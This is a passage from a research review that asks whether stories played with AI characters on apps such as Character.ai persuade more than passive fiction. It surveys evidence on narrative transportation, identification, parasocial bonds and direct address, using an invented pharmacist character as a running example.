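# Persuasive power of interactive fiction voiced by AI characters

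## The question and the argument behind it

Interactive fiction is a story whose course depends on what the user chooses, says or writes. Until recently, an author had to write every possible turn of such a story in advance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a fictional person's lines during the story, in reply to what the user has just typed or said. A character voiced this way is an AI character. Psychologists have long studied narrative persuasion, the change that passive fiction makes in what its audience thinks and does. Passive fiction means stories with fixed content that people read, hear or watch. Whether stories played with an AI character change people more than passive fiction does is a newer question, and it is harder to answer because the two differ in several ways at once.

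An invented example illustrates the differences. A town is about to vote on opening a drug consumption room, where people may inject illegal drugs with a nurse on hand. Marta, the local pharmacist, has opposed the idea for years. One night she finds a stranger unconscious behind her shop, and over the following week she changes her mind. As a short story, it takes about fifteen minutes to read and ends with Marta voting in favour.

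In the second version, the user plays an old friend who drops by after closing time. A language model, given the plot as its instructions, writes everything Marta says. The user can urge her to vote against the room, and she may do so. When the user mentions a cousin who takes heroin, Marta's next line is about the cousin. She calls the user by name. The conversation runs for an hour and resumes the next evening.

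If the players end up more favourable to the consumption room than the readers, there are at least four possible causes. The first is choice, since the players had a say in what Marta did. The second is responsiveness, or how well her words fit what the user had just written. Responsiveness doesn't require choice, because a character may answer any question while her fate stays fixed. The third is personal address, such as the use of the name and the cousin. Fan fiction had this long before chatbots. *Character.AI and the quest for immersion in fan fiction practices* (Heimberger, 2025) describes "self-insert" stories in which a placeholder, Y/N for "your name", stands in for the reader's name. Nothing else in the text changes. The fourth is length of contact, which a long novel or a soap opera also provides, without the other three.

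It matters which of the four explanations is right. If length caused the effect, a longer short story would have been just as persuasive, and AI has little to do with it. If responsiveness caused it, the effect should grow as models improve. A separate confound is that an improvised Marta may raise arguments the printed Marta never voiced, in which case the players were persuaded by a better case.

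### The forms, and how many people use them

The oldest form of interactive fiction is the branching story, in print or on a screen. The author writes every branch, and the reader picks from a short menu at each fork. Text adventures, popular on home computers from around 1980, let the player type commands, but the program can handle only the words and actions its author foresaw. Both forms offer choices but respond very little to the person making them.

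Non-player characters in video games, the people a player meets but does not control, mostly speak from dialogue trees that designers script before release. Some developers now use a language model to generate the dialogue instead. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on such characters. In the most common design, the game sends the model a single prompt containing the character's persona, the recent conversation, the state of the game world and some rules, and the model returns a line of dialogue or an action. Of the systems reviewed, 60 per cent had short-term memory and only 31 per cent had any long-term memory, so a character who talks to someone every evening may not remember the previous evening. These systems are research prototypes, some of them with no human player, so the percentages may not hold for commercial products.

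The form closest to the Marta example is role-play on a character app. Bell (2026), in *Social Chatbots and Character*, studied the best-known one, Character.ai, where users create characters or talk to those made by others. The maker supplies a name, a picture, an opening line and a longer description, and can add a voice. Users can also describe themselves, which gives the character a specific person to address. Characters range from Pip in *Great Expectations* to Michelle Obama to a generic pizza delivery man. Because the user's input partly determines the character's replies, Bell treats the result as collaborative writing between human and machine. The turns can include descriptions of actions as well as speech. On the user forum that Heimberger observed, many people wanted romantic role-play in particular.

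Good figures on use are scarce, but Character.ai's bankruptcy produced some. The company entered a court-supervised sale process in October 2026, as it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and its chief executive had to describe the business under oath. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the declaration gives about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the platform. That is about 60 hours a month, roughly the time it takes to read ten ordinary novels.

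That average calls for some caution. As Rijo points out, the same document elsewhere gives the number of users as "tens of millions", and it does not specify whether the company measured the average before or after it barred under-18s from open-ended chat. According to the declaration, usage also varies widely, so a minority of very heavy users may account for much of the total. The audience may also be shrinking, since Bell cites more than 20 million monthly users in 2024, though the two counts may rest on different methods. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported that a new owner would keep the platform running.

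Surveys give a better idea of how common this is. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and asked half of them about Character.ai. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 3 per cent of those asked use it. Across the whole sample, 4 per cent use chatbots for companionship and 25 per cent for fun or entertainment, a category that can include much besides stories.

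Teenagers are keener, or were before Character.ai began restricting minors. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 9 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used it, in a survey that ended in early October 2025, just before the restrictions began. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* gives a much larger number, and most of the gap comes from its definition of a companion. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), that survey of 1,060 teenagers also counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions. Role-play with fictional characters was only one of several example activities listed by Robb, the survey's author. Pew's figures are the safer guide to story-playing on a dedicated app, and they describe a small minority of people. If the court figures are anywhere near right, some of that minority spend an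 enormous amount of time at it.

### What counts as persuasion, and how to read an effect

A story can change a reader's beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which are easily confused. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that consumption rooms prevent deaths. An attitude is a leaning for or against something. An intention is a plan, such as voting yes, and behaviour is the vote itself. A change in one does not guarantee a change in the next. A reader may be convinced that the rooms save lives and still not want one on their street, and many people who intend to vote do not. Enjoying a story or spending hours on it may help to persuade a reader, but neither is itself persuasion.

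Researchers measure these outcomes on different scales, so they often convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). An effect in SDs is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores.

Say everyone rates the consumption room from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). People who received no story average 50, readers of the short story average 54 and players average 58. In every group the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores scatter around their average, is 20. The effects are then:

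- reading against no story: (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2 SD
- playing against no story: (58 − 50) / 20 = 0.4 SD
- playing against reading: (58 − 54) / 20 = 0.2 SD

Only the last of these bears on whether interactive fiction persuades more than passive fiction. An experiment without a group of readers would yield the 0.4, and researchers might credit all of it to the interaction when half came from the plot.

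A difference of 0.2 SD is "small" by a convention that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed, in which 0.5 is "medium" and 0.8 is "large". It is a slight shift for any one person, and the two groups' scores overlap by about 92 per cent. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the readers and 66 per cent of the players land on the favourable side of the scale. Across a town, that gap could settle a close vote if ratings turned into votes, which is a generous assumption.

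The size of an effect in SDs depends on who took part. Among people whose views are already similar, with a spread of 10 instead of 20, the same four points would count as 0.4 SD instead of 0.2. Small experiments also give imprecise estimates. With 100 readers and 100 players, a measured effect of 0.2 SD would fit a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5.

### The argument for concern

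The worry about AI characters is easiest to examine as five separate premises.

1. Stories persuade partly by absorbing people. Someone deep in a story, a state that psychologists call transportation, thinks up fewer objections to what the story implies.
2. Interaction absorbs people more than reading, listening or watching does.
3. An AI can adapt the story to its user and play the character convincingly.
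4. The resulting changes last, and they reach behaviour.
5. The user cannot easily notice the influence or resist it.

If all five hold, stories played with AI characters can change people's beliefs and behavior more than passive fiction does, and without their having much control over it. This could happen without anyone intending it, but someone could also do it deliberately. For example, on an app where users write the characters, a campaigner for or against the consumption room could write Marta.

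Most of these claims also apply to novels and films, which absorb people too, and any lasting influence they have may be just as hard to notice. The comparison with passive fiction depends mainly on the claims about interaction and adaptation. Any of the five claims could be false even if the others are true, so this report examines the evidence on each separately.

They could fail in at least two ways. Absorption and persuasion may go together only because people are more easily absorbed in stories they already agree with. Interaction may also interrupt that absorption, since a player has to stop, think what to type, and then wait for a reply. Mian and colleagues found response times between 2.6 and 15 seconds in the systems they reviewed, and 15 seconds is a long pause in a conversation.

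Adaptation could even work against persuasion. If a user thinks the consumption room is a disgrace, a model that shapes Marta to suit that user may have her adopt the same opinion. The user would then leave more certain of it and no closer to the view the plot was written to favour. Marta could instead make the one argument that this user cannot dismiss. The outcome depends on how the developers trained and instructed the model, so a result from one system may not apply to another.

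Opinions measured right after the story do not show whether any change lasts through the following month. Long daily use might sustain a change. It might also wear off the novelty, or create a felt personal bond with the character, known as a parasocial relationship, that a single session cannot reproduce.

It is unclear whether users notice. Every chat on Character.ai carries a notice which, as Heimberger records, tells users to "treat everything it says as fiction". From this, users can learn that Marta is invented, but not who wrote her or why she keeps coming back to the vote. Users may not understand even that she is invented. Bell concludes from posts on a Character.ai forum that users can mistake where a chatbot's words come from, though forum posts cannot show how common the mistake is.

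The consequences also differ depending on which premise is false. If interaction is no more absorbing than reading, an AI character might still persuade through the bond or by arguing well. An effect that fades within a week could still matter if that week is the one before a vote. The claim about noticing and resisting has less to do with how strong the influence is than with whether it is manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. If users can see what Marta is doing and push back, her influence is roughly like that of a novelist who writes to promote a cause.

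## How much ordinary stories persuade, and why

The argument for concern rests on two claims: that stories change what people think and do, and that they do so partly by absorbing people. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. It also sets the baseline for AI characters, because a film or short story on the same subject would have some effect too.

### What films, television and radio achieve

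The largest recent estimate comes from *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments on stories in film, television, radio and podcasts. It searched work from 2009 to 2020 and includes 77 comparisons involving 24,380 people in 12 countries. The stories ranged from *The Hunger Games* to a sitcom designed to reduce prejudice against Arabs and Muslims. The experiments assigned people at random to get the story or not, so any systematic difference between the groups afterwards comes from what they watched or heard.

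In 63 of the comparisons, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. In the other 14, it received equivalent information in a non-story form. The table gives the results in SDs, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets. This interval is roughly the range of true average effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one | Story against the same information without a story |
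|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.276 (0.149 to 0.404) | 0.444 (−0.541 to 1.429) |
| Beliefs | 0.316 (0.082 to 0.550) | 0.008 (−0.322 to 0.339) |
| Intentions | 0.299 (0.114 to 0.484) | 0.107 (−0.251 to 0.466) |
| Behaviour | 0.210 (0.008 to 0.411) | 0.142 (−0.158 to 0.442) |
| All outcomes | 0.236 (0.139 to 0.332) | 0.231 (−0.133 to 0.595) |

Stories clearly persuade people more than no message does. On the scale for the drug consumption room, where the standard deviation was 20 points, an effect of 0.276 on attitudes would move the average person about 5.5 points out of 100. The estimated effect on behaviour is only just distinguishable from zero. Rahmani and colleagues also looked at what people think others do or approve of, and at how important they consider an issue, but too few experiments measured these to support a conclusion.

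Stories made to persuade and stories made as ordinary entertainment had nearly the same average effect (0.233 and 0.241). This isn't a clean comparison, because the two kinds of story dealt with different topics and researchers tended to test them in different settings. Still, it suggests that a story can persuade its audience even when its makers didn't intend it to, and the same may be true of a character written for fun.

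The setting mattered more. The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories and 0.276 online, but only 0.112 in field experiments, which reach people in conditions closer to their ordinary lives. The interval for the field experiments runs from −0.080 to 0.303, so those experiments alone don't rule out an effect of zero. Villagers listening to a story on the radio can leave partway through, which laboratory participants can't easily do. The field average is probably the better guide to what stories do outside an experiment, and it comes to about two points on the consumption-room scale.

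### Stories against plain messages

The right-hand column of the table gives weaker support for stories. None of the differences between stories and plain messages is statistically reliable, and the estimate for beliefs is practically zero. In the bottom row, stories beat plain messages by as much as they beat no message. Taken at face value, this would mean that plain messages have no effect, which is hard to believe. The two figures come from different experiments, and the comparison with plain messages is too uncertain to rely on.

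*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies in which people received a single story or a single non-story message, then answered questions both immediately and later. The stories included print and true stories, and all but two of the studies that followed people up dealt with health. Stories were more persuasive than non-story messages by 0.14 SD immediately (0.048 to 0.239) and 0.16 SD later (0.062 to 0.261). The follow-ups came 62 days after the message on average, and 180 days at the latest.

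This fits the results of Rahmani and colleagues, since 0.14 lies well inside their interval. The difference in precision may come partly from Oschatz and Marker's statistical method, which some methodologists advise against when there are fewer than 25 studies because it can understate how much results vary.

If the effects of a story and a leaflet fade at the same pace, the gap between them can stay about the same while little remains of either, so a steady advantage doesn't show that the story has a lasting effect. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 in measurements taken immediately and 0.199 in those taken more than a day later, but the two figures came from different experiments. When researchers went back to the same people, they nearly always found that the effect had shrunk, though in some cases part of it survived for more than a year.

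The result in Oschatz and Marker most relevant to interactive fiction also gives the least support to the idea that stories are especially persuasive. In the seven of their 14 studies that used a story identified as fictional, the advantage over a plain message was 0.07 SD immediately and 0.08 SD later, and both intervals include zero. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), which reviewed 30 earlier systematic reviews, found that stories have an advantage overall but that the evidence is mixed when the alternative is statistics.

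A reasonable guess is that putting a message into a story adds at most 0.1 or 0.2 SD, and perhaps nothing when the story is fiction. Marta's change of heart might move readers two to four points further than a leaflet with the same content, or no further at all. Any serious test of an AI character should therefore compare it with a good leaflet as well as the short story.

### What transportation is

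Most explanations of how stories persuade go back to *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000). Green and Brock took the idea of transportation from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared reading to a journey in which the reader leaves the ordinary world, loses touch with some of it, and comes back slightly changed. They define transportation as a mental process that combines attention, imagery and feeling, and focuses all of a person's mental capacities on the events of the story.

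Transportation into a story differs from thinking hard about a message. Standard theories of persuasion in 2000 gave the main role to elaboration, which means weighing a message's arguments against what one already knows. Elaboration spreads attention to memories, facts and opinions that might bear on the claim, while transportation narrows it to the story. Transportation also differs from having a stake in the subject, since someone can be absorbed in *Hamlet* without caring who inherits the Danish throne.

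Later research suggests that readers absorbed in a story are less cut off from the world than earlier work implied. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) write that attention rises and falls during a story and is most focused at moments of suspense. They also describe a study in which people who were more transported thought more about themselves and the real world. Such thoughts can strengthen the story's message if they agree with it. When a person's own experience contradicts the story, they may start to read critically, and transportation breaks down.

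### How absorption might change a mind

If a leaflet states that consumption rooms save lives, a sceptic can ask who paid for the research or point to a town where such a room caused trouble. This is called counterarguing, and it is the usual way people defend an opinion. The short story about Marta describes a stranger lying unconscious behind a shop and makes no such claim. To object, the reader would have to stop, work out what the story implies about drug policy, and think of a reason why it is wrong. Someone who badly wants to know whether the stranger survives is unlikely to do this.

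Green and Brock connect this to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. On this view, a transported reader has neither the spare capacity nor the wish to make that effort, and so accepts the story without disputing it.

They propose two further routes. Vivid imagery can make a scene resemble something the reader has lived through, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. Emotion also draws readers to the characters. Readers who like Marta may give more weight to her reasons for changing her mind, even before they identify with her in the stricter sense of taking on her perspective.

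There is some evidence that stories provoke less counterarguing than other messages do. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) pooled 15 results from nine experiments that compared the two. The average correlation was −0.13, equivalent to a modest reduction of about 0.26 SD.

Less counterarguing may not always help the persuader, either. Someone who has stopped weighing arguments will miss the good ones along with the bad. In the three experiments of *Strategic Storytelling*, putting facts into a story could strengthen or weaken their effect. If Marta has an excellent case for the consumption room, a gripping plot might distract the reader from it.

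### The experiments of Green and Brock

To test the theory, Green and Brock needed a measure of transportation. They asked readers to rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, including statements about how mentally involved they had been and how clearly they could picture each character. They then added up each reader's ratings to get a transportation score between 15 and 105.

The main story was "Murder at the Mall", a true account adapted from a bestselling book about dying. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. Afterwards, readers answered questions about things the story implies but never states, such as how often stabbings happen, whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, and whether people generally get what they deserve.

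Green and Brock ran three experiments with this story, on 97, 69 and 274 students, and in each compared the more transported half of the readers with the less transported half. Across the three, the more transported readers thought stabbings were more frequent, wanted tighter limits on psychiatric patients and saw the world as less just. They also liked Katie and her sister better. In the largest experiment, the two halves differed by about 0.3 SD in their beliefs about violence and by about the same amount in their beliefs about injustice. The result for psychiatric patients was weaker and became reliable only when the researchers combined the experiments.

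In the second experiment, readers also went back through the text and circled "false notes", meaning anything that rang untrue. The less transported half circled 10.5 passages on average and the more transported half 4.1. This is what the theory predicts if transportation suppresses doubt. But the readers circled passages after finishing the story, so the counts may also reflect how much they liked it.

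None of these comparisons shows that transportation changed anyone's beliefs, because readers were not randomly assigned to their halves. People who already think the world is violent may find a story about a murder more gripping. Another trait, such as reading carefully or being easily moved, may also explain both the transportation and the beliefs. In a later study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), Green found that people who were more transported into a story about a gay man's fraternity reunion also found it more realistic, but it is hard to say which came first. Readers who knew something about fraternities or had a gay friend or relative were also more transported, and they presumably held different views before reading the story.

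To check whether transportation is only a sign of prior agreement, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how transported the students became, but transportation did predict how much their views on psychiatric patients and justice changed. This counts against the prior-agreement explanation, though the other traits could still explain the result. With only 50 students, the study could also easily have missed a moderate link between earlier beliefs and transportation.

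The proper solution is to change transportation and see whether beliefs change too, but this proved difficult. In their second experiment, Green and Brock told some readers to immerse themselves like an actor preparing a role, and others to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. The instructions barely affected transportation and had no reliable effect on beliefs. Some of the readers looking for hard words said they got caught up in the murder and forgot their task. The immersion instructions failed again in the third experiment.

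For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", and made readers confirm that they had understood the instructions. In the story, a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe. The boy makes a knife but cannot bring himself to kill the dog, the dog does not attack him, and a pilot rescues them both after seeing the knife glint in the sun. The students then rated statements about loyalty and friendship from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning closer agreement with the story. Another 135 students, who had read an unrelated story or none, rated the same statements.

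Students who didn't read the story averaged 4.50, those who hunted for words in it 4.65, and those who read it normally 4.86. Normal reading therefore had an effect of about 0.6 SD, and hunting for words removed more than half of it. The students who hunted for words also reported less transportation, 59 points against 64. This is causal evidence that a task that interferes with absorption can also reduce persuasion.

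It is less certain exactly what the task interfered with. Students who hunted for words made more mistakes about the plot, though on average they got only about half a question wrong out of five. When Green and Brock controlled for these mistakes, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable. When they controlled instead for how many story elements the students mentioned in their own words, the difference remained reliable. Neither measure of comprehension predicted beliefs, so poor understanding probably isn't the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

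All four experiments also compared readers who were told the story was fact with readers who were told it was fiction. The label made no difference to transportation and little or none to beliefs. In the experiments with the murder story, many readers couldn't recall the label, but in the fourth experiment nearly all could, and it still made no difference. On this evidence, telling people that a character is fictional will do little to protect them from being persuaded by the story.

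### How much of the effect transportation explains

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) pooled 132 results from 76 articles. It proposes that how transported a person becomes depends partly on whether the story has characters one can identify with, a plot one can picture, and events that could really happen. It also depends on the person's familiarity with the topic, attention, and general tendency to become absorbed. In the model, transportation then leads to stronger feelings, fewer critical thoughts, and beliefs, attitudes and intentions closer to those of the story.

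Each link is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Transportation correlated 0.57 with feelings, 0.44 with attitudes, 0.31 with intentions, 0.26 with beliefs and −0.20 with critical thoughts. The audience's tendency to become absorbed correlated with transportation (0.30) about as strongly as an easily imagined plot did (0.29), and the plot had the strongest correlation of any story feature.

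Van Laer and colleagues define an attitude as how favourably people judge the plot, so the large figure for attitudes does not necessarily mean that absorbed readers changed their minds about anything outside the story. The correlation with beliefs, 0.26, is closer to persuasion in the sense used here. Its square is about 0.07, so differences in transportation are associated with about 7 per cent of the variation in beliefs. Van Laer and colleagues had too little data to examine behaviour or to test whether the links form a causal chain.

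Green and Brock's fourth experiment allows a rough check. Hunting for words lowered transportation by about 0.4 SD. With a correlation of 0.26 between transportation and agreement with the story, that drop should lower agreement by about 0.1 SD. Agreement actually fell by about 0.3 SD. The estimate is imprecise, with only about 80 readers in each group, and a short questionnaire can't capture everything about absorption. But the simplest explanation is that the task also lowered agreement in another way, such as by making people take in less of the story.

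Oschatz and Marker tested the chain more directly, using the studies in their sample that had measured transportation. Stories did transport people more than plain messages did. But people who were more transported were hardly more persuaded, and transportation accounted for only about 0.01 of stories' immediate persuasive advantage of 0.14. It explained no reliable part of the delayed advantage. If transportation is the main reason stories persuade more than plain messages, it should have explained far more of their advantage.

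This test rests on a handful of studies with little statistical power, and it is odd to ask people how transported they were by a brochure. The mechanism may also vary with the audience. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* compares three samples of people who received the same story, and the patterns of transportation and counterarguing differed across the samples. An average across such groups can hide an effect that is strong in some of them.

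*Storytelling in the digital era* (van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti, 2019), a newer meta-analysis, pooled 138 results and found that transportation was more strongly linked to persuasion when stories were made by ordinary users rather than professionals, and when people received the story alone. Both conditions describe a character app fairly well, so transportation might matter more there. However, these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, and the studies predate today's AI characters.

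Stories do persuade, and they persuade less when people are distracted from them. Some evidence also suggests that absorption persuades by lowering people's guard, but this seems to explain only a small share of the effect. This matters for interactive fiction because researchers often treat a high score for transportation, or absorption in a story, as a sign that a new medium will persuade. If the link between absorption and persuasion is as weak as it looks, an AI character could be far more absorbing than a novel but only slightly more persuasive.

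### Winning an audience

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories are also influential because people choose to spend time with them. Suppose that a drama and an informational film about the consumption room each move their viewers by 0.2 SD. If 400 people in a town watch the drama and 100 watch the informational film, the drama has four times the total effect, although it is no more persuasive to any one viewer. The drama may also reach different people, such as a firm opponent who would probably throw away a leaflet supporting the room but might watch a thriller about a pharmacist.

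The evidence for this is indirect. In several of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues collected, participants enjoyed the story more than the plain version. For example, viewers rated a drama about detecting cervical cancer as more interesting than an informational film on the subject. But people who enjoy a story in a laboratory might not choose it over football or the news. None of the experiments that compared a story with a plain message let people decline to watch, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

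The same distinction applies to AI characters. An hour with Marta might persuade people no better than an hour with a novel, yet she could still have more influence if they came back to her every evening. If the average of two hours a day on Character.ai is accurate, that is a realistic possibility. An experiment that gives players and readers equal time would miss this advantage. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would not measure it properly either, because heavy users chose to spend more time there.

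## Identifying with a character and forming a bond with one

Absorption seems to explain only a small share of a story's persuasive effect, so some of the rest may come from the characters. Audiences mainly relate to a character either by seeing events as the character does or by feeling that they know the character personally.

Identification means taking on a character's perspective, goals and feelings while the story lasts. The usual definition comes from the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen. Green and Appel quote his 2001 wording, in which a "loss of self-awareness" gives way to a stronger emotional and cognitive connection with the character. The psychologist Keith Oatley puts more weight on goals. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* (2017) summarises his view that readers adopt the character's plans, so they feel joy when the plans succeed and sadness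 or anger when they fail.

The second is a parasocial relationship, a bond that an audience member feels with a media figure while still seeing themselves as a separate person. It resembles a friendship, except that the figure doesn't know the audience member exists. Parasocial interaction is the short-lived version, a feeling of being in contact with the character during a scene.

On the night Marta finds the stranger, she hears a noise, goes out behind the pharmacy with a torch and sees a man on the ground, barely breathing. A reader who identifies with her is afraid that he will die in front of them and, like her, wants to get him breathing properly. A reader who thinks of Marta as a friend is afraid for her, and wants to tell her to lock the door and call an ambulance. If the narrator then mentions a second man in the shadows, whom Marta hasn't seen, the reader who thinks of her as a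 friend becomes much more afraid, although Marta is no more frightened than before.

Most readers probably do some of both. Identification also differs from transportation, though the two often occur together. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* describes an experiment by Tal-Or and Cohen that changed each separately. Making a character more or less sympathetic affected identification, while revealing a future event instead of a past one affected viewers' sense of being present in the story.

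### Changing whose viewpoint tells the story

Identification is easier to manipulate than transportation because a writer can keep a story's events the same and change only whose thoughts and feelings the reader sees.

*Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues, 2012) reports two such experiments. *Stories in Action*, a review of research on how stories affect people, describes plots that match them. In the first experiment, 120 people read about a job interview for a web designer, from the viewpoint of either the applicant or the programmer doing the hiring. In the second, 200 people read about two sisters who disagree about euthanasia for their mother, who has been in an irreversible coma for more than a month. People who read the story from the viewpoint of the sister against euthanasia identified with her more, and were less favourable to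 considering it afterwards, than those who read it from the other sister's.

In both experiments, viewpoint changed identification and attitudes. De Graaf and colleagues also tested for mediation, estimating whether viewpoint affected attitudes through readers' reported identification. Identification with one of the characters mediated the effect in the interview story, and identification with both did so in the euthanasia story.

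The two versions of a story might still differ in how well they argue each side. Hoeken and Fikkers (2014), in *Issue-relevant thinking and identification as mechanisms of narrative persuasion*, dealt with this problem by showing every reader the same arguments. In their story, a student argues with a friend about raising tuition fees. In one version the student supports the rise and the friend opposes it, and in the other they swap opinions and arguments.

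The readers were also students, so they had an interest in low fees. Yet Hoeken (2017), in *Narrative impact*, reports that they identified more with the viewpoint character even when he wanted fees to rise, and that they were more favourable to the rise when he supported it. About half of them thought about the pros and cons while reading. Those thoughts were related to their final attitudes, but the viewpoint character's position mattered much more. Readers who were more involved in the story were no less likely to have such thoughts, which is further evidence against the idea that absorption stops critical thinking.

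Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, compared how viewpoint and similarity affect identification. In their first study, 120 participants, half of them law students, read about a conflict between a lawyer defending a murderer and the victim's widow. The law students identified more with the lawyer, except when the widow told the story, when they identified more with her. The second study, also with 120 participants, showed the same pattern among medical students reading about a conflict between a family doctor and a patient's son. Viewpoint also affected attitudes through identification, but not among readers who felt very similar to the professional's opponent.

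These experiments provide stronger evidence for a causal effect of viewpoint than of identification. The researchers assigned viewpoint at random but only measured identification, and telling a story from one person's viewpoint also has other effects, such as explaining that person's reasons more fully and perhaps making them seem more trustworthy. The samples were also small. If each version of the interview story had 60 readers, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 SD or more. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

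A model could easily give Marta the user's age, job or home town, but on present evidence this would do little to make the user identify with her. Green and Appel cite two meta-analyses that found only small effects of similarity, though the first found larger effects when the similarity was psychological. *Stories in Action* describes an experiment in which students agreed more with a story when the protagonist shared their living arrangements, but this depended on whether they related the story to their own lives. So if Marta's line about the user's cousin persuades, it may do so by reminding the user of the cousin, even if the user doesn't identify with Marta.

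### Three kinds of resistance

In 2008 the communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed a model of how entertainment overcomes people's resistance to persuasion. Shen, Seung and colleagues (2017), in *The psychological mechanisms of persuasive impact from narrative communication*, list the three forms of resistance in her model: counterarguing, reactance (the urge to push back when a message seems to threaten one's freedom to decide), and a sense of invulnerability (the belief that a danger only concerns other people).

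Each way of engaging with a story seems best suited to lowering a particular kind of resistance, which for transportation is counterarguing. A parasocial bond mainly lowers reactance, because advice from someone who feels like a friend sounds less like an order. Identification can weaken the reader's sense of invulnerability. A reader who has spent twenty minutes as the sister of the man behind the pharmacy may find it harder to think of overdoses as something that happens to other families.

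The division isn't strict. Shen and colleagues expected identification to reduce reactance and counterarguing too, since people are less likely to resist a view that feels like their own.

Some evidence supports the route through vulnerability. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* cites work by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi in which identification with characters in a television series influenced how viewers saw the risk of teenage pregnancy and, in turn, their intentions to have safe sex. Evidence for the other routes is less consistent. According to Shen and colleagues, the same work found more counterarguing among transported viewers, although the model predicts less.

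Shen and colleagues tested a broader version of the model online with 374 people, using four clips about sexual health from well-known television series. Transportation and identification were linked to persuasion, directly and through lower reactance. Parasocial interaction had no link of its own once the analysis accounted for the other two.

Parasocial interaction, the process most like chatting with an AI character, has the weakest support in this test. A bond with a character could still help persuade people. The three measures overlapped, which makes it hard to isolate what parasocial interaction adds, and a short clip gives viewers little time to grow attached to anyone.

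### When a character speaks to the audience

Characters on screen usually behave as if the camera weren't there, but some speak to the viewer. Within passive fiction, experiments on these characters provide the closest comparison to an AI character who says "you" in every line.

In *Sensing the Media Character*, Razpurker-Apfeld and Tal-Or (2023) randomly assigned 116 people to one of three clips that differed in the protagonist's style of address. Looking straight at the audience increased parasocial interaction but not identification. Looking at a partner in the scene increased identification but not parasocial interaction. Viewers the protagonist looked at directly also rated their own room as noisier, warmer and more crowded, as if another person were there.

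In *A penchant for the immoral*, Oliver, Bilandzic, Cohen and colleagues (2019) found a less clean separation between identifying with a character and forming a bond with one. Their first experiment used the television series *House of Cards*, in which a scheming politician confides in the camera, and their second used a written story. In both, direct address made people feel more that they were interacting with the character, and more complicit in what he did. People who felt this more strongly also identified with him more. This may be because a character who confides in the audience reveals much more of his private thoughts than one who merely looks at the viewer, and the viewpoint experiments also changed people's access to a character's thoughts.

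People can feel addressed without being persuaded, though. Rosaen, Dibble and Hartmann (2019) showed 465 people short health messages on video and varied whether the speaker's body faced them. Viewers felt more in contact with the speaker when faced, but this had no significant effect on their attitudes to the recommended behaviour or on how persuasive they found the message. Viewers who felt more in contact did find the message more persuasive, but this may be because they liked the speaker or already agreed. Facing viewers may still have a small benefit, since an experiment of this size with two equal groups could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

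Direct address may matter more for trust. In *Look me in the eyes*, an experiment with 255 viewers, Atad and Cohen found that viewers had a stronger parasocial experience when a journalist addressed them directly, and that this experience contributed to how credible they found the journalist. However, a journalist reporting the news is in a different position from an invented pharmacist, and people who find a source credible don't always change their minds.

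If these results carry over, a user chatting with Marta should have a strong sense that someone is there, but may identify with her less than a reader of the short story does. They may not carry over directly, because direct address stands out on screen, where it is rare, but is normal in a chat. The politician in *House of Cards* also says the same lines whoever is watching, while Marta's lines depend on what the user has written. That makes "parasocial", which means a one-sided bond, an awkward word for what happens in the chat.

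The word "you" can also address the user, as when Marta asks "Did you lock your bike?", or make the user a character in the scene, as when a narrator writes "You push open the pharmacy door". *Tracking your emotions*, a study of readers' eye movements, cites evidence that this second use gets readers to take the protagonist's perspective more steadily than "I" does. Role-play with an AI can mix both uses in a single reply, and they may have opposite effects, since the narration puts the user inside a character's perspective while Marta's question keeps the user outside hers.

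### Playing one character and talking to another

In the AI version of the story, the user plays Marta's old friend, Jo. Participants in the experiments above followed characters without playing one, so the predictions below are inferences from passive media. They assume that Jo opposes the drug consumption room and Marta supports it.

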